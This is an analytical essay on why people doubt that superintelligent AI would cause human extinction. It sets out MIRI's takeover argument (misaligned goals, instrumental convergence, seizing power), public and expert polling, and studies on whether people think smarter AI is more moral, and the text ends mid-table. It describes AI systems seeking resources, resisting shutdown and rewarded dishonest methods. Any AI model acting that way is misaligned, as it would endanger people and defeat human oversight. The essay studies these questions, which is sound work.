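# Why people find it implausible that advanced AI would kill everyone

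## The claim and the three steps of the doubt

For more than twenty years, a small group of researchers has argued that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, and nobody has built it yet. Many people who hear the argument do not believe it. They expect a very capable machine to get along with people, they ask what would make it want to kill anyone, and they want whoever predicts extinction to prove it.

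The best-known statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. The institute works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's level of understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They say they do not mean this as hyperbole.

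The sentence is a conditional. It gives no date, and it allows that some future method might be safe. A reviewer for Lawfare also took the book's real focus to be what might happen if engineers succeed. Soares is a little more tentative in conversation, telling Yascha Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that everybody dying is the "most likely outcome". The extinction claim, then, is that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill all humans.

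The argument that advanced AI would kill everyone has four steps: someone builds a superintelligence, its goals are not the ones its makers intended, it gains power over people, and people die as a result of what it pursues. MIRI's *The Problem*, a long essay for general readers, argues for each step.

On the first link, MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at human level. The Go program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human player in three days, without seeing any human games. A common objection is that systems trained on human writing can only remix what humans already know. Soares answered it for Mounk with the example of a nurse who records what happened to a patient after a dose of epinephrine. The nurse only has to write down what happened, but a machine that must predict the nurse's next word needs to know what epinephrine does, so predicting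 perfectly would require better than human ability.

MIRI uses the word "goal" without implying emotion. A system has a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish does this on a board when it plans towards a win and replans after its opponent gets in the way. MIRI expects superintelligence to do it in the physical world, because long and complicated projects need that persistence. MIRI also argues that developers cannot choose the goal with any precision. It compares them with natural selection, which favoured whatever helped people leave descendants, yet produced people who want sweet and fatty food. Those tastes matched good nutrition until people invented junk food. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, as the orthogonality thesis claims, then more intelligence would not correct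 a wrong goal.

To explain how advanced AI could gain the upper hand, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In one week, they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to run fewer.

How much this link in the argument has to prove depends on what "superintelligence" means. Soares defined it for Mounk as AI better than the best human at every mental task, which leaves open whether it could defeat all of humanity acting together. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines it as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities, including military ones. Such a system would have most of the advantage by definition, so a sceptic would do better to ask whether anyone will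 ever build one. The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence.

The last step is human death, which in MIRI's account doesn't require an AI to hate people, just as builders don't hate the crabgrass they clear from a construction site. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that machines with very different goals would share intermediate aims, such as getting resources and avoiding interference. People could die because a machine took what they need to live or because they stood in its way.

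Since each link presupposes the ones before it, the probability at the end of the chain is a product:

P(everyone dies, given superintelligence) = P(wrong goals, given superintelligence) × P(upper hand, given wrong goals) × P(everyone dies, given the upper hand)

MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at upward of 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. If the claim depends on three equally likely steps, each needs a probability of about 97% for the product to reach 90%. At 80% each the product is 51%, and at 60% each it is 22%, so a person can find every step more likely than not and still reject the claim. Each probability must assume that the earlier steps hold. Someone who asks "could a computer beat us?" while picturing today's computers, instead of a superintelligence with goals of its own, will set the second probability too low.

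### Extinction, loss of control and lesser harm

People often accept part of this claim and reject the rest, and the words they use tend to make it unclear which part they reject. Extinction means that no humans remain. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether or not anyone dies. Large-scale harm is broader than extinction and includes disasters that kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people but leave survivors.

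Mass death and loss of control can each happen without the other. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads as fast as measles and kills as reliably as Ebola. If the machine complies, a large part of humanity may die even though the machine did exactly what its user wanted. A machine might also take control and let people live. One commenter on the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%.

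Michael Nielsen, a research scientist, thinks people mistakenly treat these as one danger. Because they know technology as something humans ultimately control, they find a rogue machine hard to believe in, and so they dismiss the whole danger, including the part that needs no rogue machine. He worries about the power that such systems would give to whoever or whatever wields it. That seems right as far as it goes, since a good argument against machines turning on people doesn't address the danger from the cultist. But the cultist example also doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument depends on a machine with goals of its own.

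Someone can also think the risk is serious without thinking that death is the default, meaning what happens unless people take some particular step to prevent it. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Defense Department's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book but disagreed with its title. He was sceptical that the current path leads to extinction, though he allowed that this "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part", and he still wanted prudent precautions.

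Several people who build these systems hold some version of that position. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25% chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which is a wider category than extinction. Jan Leike, while he led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, gave a range of 10% to 90%. These are guesses, and there are no past cases to check them against.

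Yudkowsky and Soares collect such numbers in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online supplement, and find them appalling even if accurate. They point out that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The comparison is a strong argument that a 10% risk is intolerable, but it gives no reason to think the true figure is 90%. A reader could accept everything it implies about how AI companies should behave and still think humanity would probably survive.

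### How present systems are made

What a machine does "by default" depends on how people make it. The systems at issue today are mostly large language models (LLMs), which developers first train to predict human text and then adjust with further training. These stages reward different things. Teaching slides from UT Austin's *How models are made* list among common misunderstandings the idea that training is one process that simply gets longer and bigger.

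In the first stage of training, developers have the model repeatedly guess the next token, a fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Soares describes these numbers as trillions of knobs, each turned trillions of times.

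After only the first stage of training, a model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico gives two versions of the same model a prompt from someone who feels overwhelmed at work and asks what to do. The version with only first-stage training continues the prompt as a passage of text, while the version with further training answers as an assistant would.

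Part of that further training is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a system for outcomes, whatever actions produce them. In one form, human evaluators rate the model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly. In another, the model writes out long chains of reasoning about problems, and training strengthens whatever produced the chains that reached a solution.

Both sides of the dispute can find support in how LLMs are trained. Learning to predict what people write is close to imitative learning, which trains a system to do what a human would do in the same situation. This gives people a real reason to expect humanlike behavior from an LLM. Rewarding solutions supports the other side, because a method no decent person would use earns the same reward as an honest one if the checker cannot tell them apart.

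Nobody writes out the finished system's behaviour at any stage. Soares says that developers grow these systems, and on the podcast Clearer Thinking he based his whole case on this, arguing that they have very little ability to make what they grow care about good things. The opacity is a problem for everyone in this debate, however, because nobody can open the model and find a line that makes it dangerous or kind.

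### The doubt

Hardly anyone lays the common doubt out as an argument, but it has a definite structure:

1. A capable machine will be cooperative by default.
2. A departure from cooperation needs a special motive.
3. Whoever predicts the departure must prove it.

The steps of the doubt appear separately in discussions of the book. *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of its online supplement, lists questions the book takes up. One is whether sufficiently intelligent AIs will discover that the right thing to do is to help everyone flourish, a version of cooperation by default. Another is what motive an AI would have for wiping people out. The demand for proof is clearest in Reason, whose reviewer calls the claim extraordinary, asks for extraordinary evidence, and says the book offers a chain of thought experiments.

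Some people who take the risk seriously also make that demand for evidence. Amodei, who puts the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10 to 25%, complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the loudest voices on AI risk in 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them". Nielsen traces much of the disagreement among experts to whether they want concrete, direct proof of catastrophe before they worry or, like him, will act on simplified models and rough arguments.

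In daily life the same reasoning works well. Suppose a family hires an electrician they have never met. She knows far more about wiring than they do and could burn the house down. They let her in anyway, and if a neighbour said she was going to kill them all, they would ask why she would do that and how he knew. In the family's long experience, nearly all tradespeople do the job and leave. The electrician presumably has the usual human horror of killing, and she would go to prison if she killed them. The family can therefore reasonably expect the neighbour to give evidence for his accusation.

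Her skill makes her useful but contributes almost nothing to her safety, which comes from her being a person among other people, with human feelings and human reasons to behave. Doubters assume that something else would keep a capable machine safe, while defenders of the extinction claim think that nothing reliably would.

The doubt is mainly about whether advanced AI would have the wrong goals and whether it would then kill everyone. Someone can have this doubt and still think that superintelligence is coming soon and would win any fight it started. Someone who believes that such machines are centuries away, or that people could always switch them off, has a different objection, which needs different evidence.

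Each step can be right or wrong independently of the others. Experiments on trained systems can provide evidence about whether machines cooperate by default. Whether killing everyone would require a special motive is mostly a question about how goals lead to actions, and the burden of proof depends on the rules of argument and the consequences of being wrong. Even if machines cooperate in nearly all their dealings with people, one of them might still do terrible damage in pursuit of some ordinary goal, without any special motive. Capable machines with no tendency to cooperate would still need some reason to kill everyone, if only a practical one, and a forecaster who says 90% would still have to justify that number.

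The burden of proof can also shift by itself. An engineer has to show that a new bridge will stand, even when the bridge is sound, and residents don't have to prove that it will fall.

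## Who doubts the claim, and whether hearing the case changes minds

Most Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to a poll of 2,064 US adults that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so presumably had no opinion.

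Other pollsters found similar majorities that month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, but would rather slow development than stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not.

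Public First began its fieldwork the day after Amodei published an essay urging American AI companies to slow down. Warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news that month, and a researcher had just left Anthropic, accusing it of gambling with people's lives. Some of the concern may fade as the news coverage does.

These majorities also don't mean that most Americans accept the extinction claim. Someone who sees a moderate risk agrees only that AI might destroy humanity. Fewer people say that extinction is likely or that the risk is high. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of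 NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. So most people still doubt the claim, but only about one American in five dismisses the possibility. The typical doubter seems to think extinction is possible but unlikely.

### What the questions measure

The share of Americans who appear to believe in the danger depends heavily on what the pollster asks them to agree to.

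| Source | Fieldwork or publication, 2026 | What respondents agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune, on the Politico poll | September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| The Express Tribune, on the Politico poll | September | Significant risk or almost certain | 37% |
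| The Pulse of NH, on the ABC poll | October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Jain | May to June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

The polls also differ in date and sample, so wording can't explain every gap. But one person could easily give answers that look inconsistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may be very concerned, because everyone would die. She might call the risk moderate or small, depending on what she compares it with. If a pollster asks whether extinction is likely, she has to answer no.

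"Concerned" is the hardest of these words to interpret. For years, YouGov has asked people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI might end the human race. A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* complained that this wording mixes up how probable people think the outcome is with how bad they think it would be. It is easier to agree that AI "could someday" threaten humanity than to say you are concerned in either sense. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on another YouGov survey, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In the same year, fewer than half of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI might end the human race.

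Earlier questions in a poll can also influence the answers to later ones. YouGov's first poll on the subject mentioned a proposed pause in AI development and fears of profound risks before asking about extinction. YouGov therefore ran it again without that lead-in and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. The results hardly changed, with 18% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned and 10% choosing "impossible", so the questionnaire probably didn't create the concern. The concern wasn't specific to AI either, which ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction by the share of people concerned. When YouGov asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, without naming one, 41% were concerned. Either people think of AI whenever someone mentions technology, or these polls partly measure a more general unease.

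YouGov's question also covers the longest period, over which concern has not risen steadily. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults and found 46% very or somewhat concerned. That November, it found 43% among 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, using the same wording. YouGov (2025) then recorded a rise from 37% in March to 43% in June, the same level as in November 2023.

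After that, Americans divided by politics. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If better evidence or wider exposure to the argument fully explained the rise, conservatives should have become more concerned too, since both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress. People may be taking their cue from politicians they trust, and President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". The party gap depends on the question's wording. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, but in the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

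### The danger from people and the danger from machines

Quinnipiac's pollsters also asked people which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing it. Of those asked, 52% chose humans, 33% chose AI agents, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

That is what we would expect if people find it hard to believe that an AI would have a motive to kill. People already know that some humans want to kill, so a murderer with a powerful tool needs less explanation than a machine that turns on people by itself. Nielsen's doomsday cultist is therefore closer to what most Americans fear than anything in Yudkowsky and Soares.

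However, a forced choice makes people pick one danger even if they think both are serious, and the CBS poll suggests that many people do worry about machines acting on their own. The one adult in three who, in the forced choice, feared autonomous agents *more* than human misuse is also a large share for an idea that many people call science fiction.

People worry more about nearer, more familiar harms than about either version of extinction. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure systems, 65% that many jobs would be lost, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. In Chapman University's survey of American fears, described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI "harming the political process" ranked third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S.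 are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life has risen over several years. Not all of this concern counts as support for the extinction claim, since someone may fear for her job because she expects AI to do exactly what its owners tell it to do.

### What AI researchers think

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) calculates that the middle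 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Only about one researcher in twenty answered above 70%, so MIRI's figure of upward of 90% is far higher than nearly all the researchers' estimates.

The extinction claim, though, is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and the survey question wasn't, so the 5% doesn't measure how plausible researchers find the claim. A researcher who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of ever arriving, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, would have to answer 5%. The question also counted permanent disempowerment, which would push answers up. The answers date from 2023, before most of the systems that now worry people existed.

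Kauk asked 241 LLMs the same question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk suspects the models mostly repeat what people have written. Anyone who asks a chatbot how worried to be may end up thinking experts agree far more than they do.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and about one in ten replied. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and said how well they knew various technical terms.

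Field found that the experts' beliefs clustered into two outlooks. Some see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent and expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge. Of all respondents, 37% expected future systems to be tools without their own goals, 35% thought people could always switch off a misbehaving system and 43% thought others overstated the catastrophic risks. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so evidently many experts thought the danger was exaggerated but that somebody should still work on it.

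Field's most discussed result concerns how familiar respondents were with AI safety concepts. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, though the answer to "why would it want to kill us?" rests on that idea. Of those who knew the term well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. The gap was wider on whether people could always just turn an AI off. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, thought so, compared with 41% of the rest.

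Field concludes that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. That could be true, but the correlation between knowing AI safety terms and worrying about AI doesn't show it. People may read about the danger because they already find it plausible. This is a real possibility in Field's sample, because about 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a fellowship programme in that subject. They know the terms from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried.

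The correlations are also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. A doubter could argue that concern, too, reflects a lack of knowledge, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less than the others about empirical machine learning, the study of how existing systems perform.

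Whether members of the public who are more familiar with AI worry about it more or less depends on how pollsters measure familiarity. In the survey from the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. Chapman's researchers found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Marketplace's correspondent pointed out that this may be because familiarity builds trust or because enthusiasts use AI more. People who had worked in the technology industry gave YouGov almost the same answers as everyone else.

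The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported that people with high AI knowledge scores were more likely to see the risks as a good reason not to build superhuman systems. But the knowledge test included questions on whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. People who already believe AI can do these things score higher, so the test partly measures the concern it is meant to explain.

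### The reasons doubters give

When Field asked respondents to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one doubter wrote that LLMs "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the pressing risk was unethical corporations, not evil AI. A third, asked what was wrong with a passage on AI danger, replied, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." These comments are close to the second and third steps of the doubt, that AI has no motive and that the claim has no proof.

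Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed a much larger collection of arguments in *Why They Disagree*. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which interviews scientists and technologists, and used LLMs to break down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one to find where the two became incompatible, setting aside disagreements that would disappear if a more basic one were resolved.

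Two-thirds of the basic disagreements about existential risk concerned what causes what (40%) or what will happen (26%). Present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements, and 11% of the disagreements were about values. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, illustrate the pattern. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects gradual progress, with people's own AI assistants screening out hostile AI much as a spam filter screens email. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that countermeasures work for threats people can recover from, and that people would have no chance to try again after extinction.

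The optimists' most common argument, made by ten guests, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Six arguments relied on the idea that AI is designed and not evolved, so it lacks the drives that would lead it to harm anyone. This is almost exactly the demand for a special motive. The argument about timing is a different objection, and it was also common among Field's respondents, 42% of whom agreed that human-beating AI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Just 27% thought existing methods could produce it. People who doubt the claim because of timing might change their minds if progress is faster than they expect.

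Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the public, and Koçak and colleagues note that they analysed the reasons people gave, which may not be why they hold their views. The LLMs also had to fill in many unstated premises, including over 40% of the value judgements, though two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 reasoning chains they checked. The finding that values matter little is therefore probably more reliable for the arguments people make in public than for what they privately believe.

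### What happens when people hear the case

If doubters mostly lack familiarity with the argument, hearing it should change their minds. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Greg Kestin, a physicist there, surveyed the audience before and after. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that LLMs might be easier to align because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

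Roughly 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The surveys used a version of the AI Impacts question, with an instruction to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded and seven ranges to choose from. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Although the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

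Newcomers moved furthest:

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The drop among self-described experts comes from two people, so it means very little. Before the talk, people who knew the argument well gave no higher estimates than people who hardly knew it, which differs from the pattern Field found. The comparison is rough because everyone in the room had chosen to attend a talk about the book.

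That self-selection is the main weakness of the study, since sceptical undergraduates seem mostly to have stayed away. Before Soares's talk, the audience's average was about three times the AI researchers' average, and 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The figure was 70% in a 2023 national poll and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates.

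Kestin and Soares had no control group either. They could have surveyed a second audience before and after an unrelated lecture to see how much answers drift when people answer twice. Without that comparison, they can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker the audience has just heard for an hour, although the survey's anonymity should have reduced that pressure. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Their survey is still decent evidence that some interested newcomers raise their estimates on the night, but it doesn't show whether they keep them a month later.

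Field's survey included a small randomised test in which software assigned each expert one of four short readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk, served as the control. The experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had about the same effect as the magazine article.

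Field takes this as a sign that the two outlooks are robust, but the 87 people who got past the reading are a small sample for that conclusion. If the software split them evenly, each text had about 22 readers. Comparing the later answers of groups that small would reliably detect only a shift of about one point on the five-point scale, or somewhat less if the analysis accounts for their earlier answers. A five-minute excerpt could have had a smaller effect that Field would probably have missed.

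Longer exposure doesn't guarantee agreement either. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts from both sides spent months in structured debate, yet their views converged very little. Specialists with settled opinions differ greatly from willing newcomers at a lecture, and neither group is much like the ordinary doubter, who has read the conclusion in a headline but never heard the argument.

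### Agreeing and carrying on

Many people who agree with the claim seem to do nothing about it. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Most of the voters who named AI therefore presumably had jobs or some other harm in mind.

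Perhaps respondents who said "likely" didn't mean it. Answering a poll has no consequences for them, and the answer may express dislike of AI companies as much as a forecast. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. But respondents could name only two issues, and people tend to name their most immediate problems and the ones they think a politician could fix. They also get used to dangers they can't affect, so someone can think a nuclear war likely in her lifetime and still vote based on the price of groceries.

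Their views on policy suggest that the concern is real but not very intense. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, another 47% wanted to slow down, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed progress. But these restrictions would all put the burden on companies, and none would require respondents to give anything up. In the October poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

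People may also hold two expectations without ever comparing them. A man could tell a pollster that AI poses a significant risk to humanity, and the next day give an AI agent access to his email and bank account because it has always done what he asked. His answer to the pollster was about AI in general, while his decision to give the agent access relied on what he expects of a capable, helpful machine. An argument that changes his answer may not change that expectation.

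## The belief that smarter machines will be kinder

People who expect a capable machine to be helpful may be relying on a simpler belief, that smarter machines are kinder. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Simon Myers of Warwick Business School and Jim Everett of the University of Kent tested whether people hold this belief. They ran nine experiments on UK adults recruited online. They report 3,895 participants in total, though the samples they list add up to 3,913. They also say that all nine experiments were pre-registered, meaning that they filed their plans before collecting data. In their supplement, they make an exception of Study 1a but also link to a registration for it.

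In most of the experiments, participants read a short description of an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In some, one group read that the agent was extremely intelligent and another that it had very low intelligence. In others, the same people rated the agent twice, first after reading that it was unintelligent and again after reading that a breakthrough had quickly made it superhumanly intelligent. The breakthrough was a new machine-learning technique for OmegaAI and a pill for Tom. The story changes only the agent's intelligence, so if people then rate OmegaAI as more moral, they have inferred that themselves.

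They did infer it. In Study 1b, OmegaAI's average morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 7 after the breakthrough, while Tom's rose from 3.99 to 4.22. Study 1a found a similar difference between separate groups, who rated the unintelligent AI 2.55 and the intelligent one 3.49. This suggests that the rise in Study 1b wasn't only due to people answering the same question twice, which might push them to change their answer.

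None of these ratings is high. Myers and Everett also asked people to compare OmegaAI with an average person. People expected a clever machine to be more moral than a stupid one, but in both of these experiments and all four pilots, they rated even the highly intelligent version as less moral than the average person.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

"Moral" can refer to moral competence, which is knowing moral norms and predicting what people will judge right or wrong, or to moral motivation, which is caring about acting morally. A con man who preys on the elderly may have plenty of moral competence, since he knows what his victims' families would think of him and plans around it.

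Participants who called a smarter AI more moral may have meant only that it would understand morality better. Hardly anyone in this debate would disagree, because understanding norms is a mental skill and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at it. But that skill wouldn't stop it from killing anyone. The belief is reassuring only if people also expect the smarter machine to care more, so Myers and Everett asked about competence and motivation separately in their last three experiments.

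Myers and Everett measured competence by asking how well the agent knew moral norms, could predict the good and bad results of its actions, and could justify what it did. They measured motivation by asking how concerned it was with avoiding harm, how motivated it was to help others, and how fair it was. They also told participants to take "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. This kept people from reading wisdom or good character into the word.

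In Study 2b, raising OmegaAI's intelligence raised its average rating for moral motivation from 2.76 to 4.51. The rating for Tom, a man, rose from 3.94 to 4.78. Myers and Everett report effect sizes of d = 1.07 for the AI and d = 0.56 for Tom, where d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, about 86% of people would have raised their rating of the AI and about 71% their rating of Tom. Competence ratings rose more, with a d of about 1.5 for both.

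Study 3 used a similar story but asked people directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait, on sliders from −50 to 50. People expected the AI's moral competence to rise (d = 1.25), along with its moral motivation (d = 0.92), trustworthiness (d = 0.78) and danger (d = 0.46). A large d here reflects how consistently people expected a rise more than its size, since the average for motivation was only 14 points out of a possible 50.

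Participants also seemed to grasp the difference between knowing what is moral and caring about it. In Study 3, those who expected a larger rise in motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness. Among people who expected the same rise in motivation, those who expected more competence trusted the agent slightly less. Myers and Everett suggest that people are wary of an agent that learns more about morality without caring more about it. So if the doubters are making a mistake, they are probably not confusing the two.

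There are two reasons to discount these results somewhat. One of the three motivation questions was about fairness and impartiality, which many people may consider a technical strength of machines. Also, someone might think a very stupid AI isn't motivated to do anything at all, so its rating can only go up. Pilot C partly addresses the second problem, since its OmegaAI started out comparable to ChatGPT. General morality rose much less there (d = 0.22), but perceived intelligence also rose by only about one point, compared with 3.4 points in Study 1b. For each extra point of perceived intelligence, morality rose by about a quarter of a point in Pilot C and a third of a point in Study 1b, so people seem to make the inference even from a realistic starting point. Pilot C didn't ask about motivation, however, so these experiments don't show whether people expect a superintelligent ChatGPT to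 care more than the present one.

### Why people might infer it

Myers and Everett emphasise that the inference was stronger for OmegaAI than for Tom. That difference may deserve less weight than they give it, because Tom started well ahead and OmegaAI had more room to rise. Even after the breakthrough, OmegaAI's motivation rating was slightly below his. In Study 3, the expected rises in motivation were nearly the same, 0.92 for OmegaAI and 0.89 for Tom. The safer conclusion is that people make the same inference about machines that they already make about each other.

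A good impression of one trait tends to improve people's impressions of other traits, which psychologists call the halo effect. Myers and Everett argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because in Study 1b, making an agent more moral raised its perceived intelligence more than making it more intelligent raised its perceived morality. Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human motives to nonhuman things, probably contributes, but by itself it doesn't explain why the effect should ever be larger for a machine.

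People may also assume that whoever builds a better AI will take care to make it behave. Myers and Everett doubt this, because their story mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence and because people made the same inference about Tom. But a participant could easily assume that OmegaAI's developers were still making sure it behaved, just as someone who reads about a faster car assumes it has brakes.

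Knowing more about AI made little difference to how moral people thought the agents were. In Study 1b, neither how much people thought they knew nor their score on a short quiz predicted their moral ratings, and results were mostly similar in the other experiments. The quiz was too easy to identify real experts, since most people in Study 2b answered every question correctly. Still, this result doesn't support the idea that ordinary familiarity with AI would change people's belief.

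### More trustworthy and more dangerous

People often didn't rate smarter machines as safer, which they should have done if they simply thought them nicer. The table gives the effect of higher intelligence on ratings of the AI in all nine experiments. From Study 2a onwards, the morality column shows moral motivation. Pilots A and B and Studies 1a and 2a compared separate groups, so their d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of ratings within the groups, and isn't strictly comparable with the other figures.

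| Experiment by Myers and Everett | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A: experts' forecasts about AI in general | +0.48 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| Pilot B: an AI that succeeds or fails at vaccine research | +0.63 | +1.13 | −0.22 |
| Pilot C: a ChatGPT-like AI becomes superintelligent | +0.22 | −0.16 | +0.80 |
| Pilot D: a basic autonomous AI becomes superintelligent | +0.38 | +0.37 | +0.68 |
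| Study 1a: intelligent or unintelligent AI | +0.76 | +1.16 | 0.00 |
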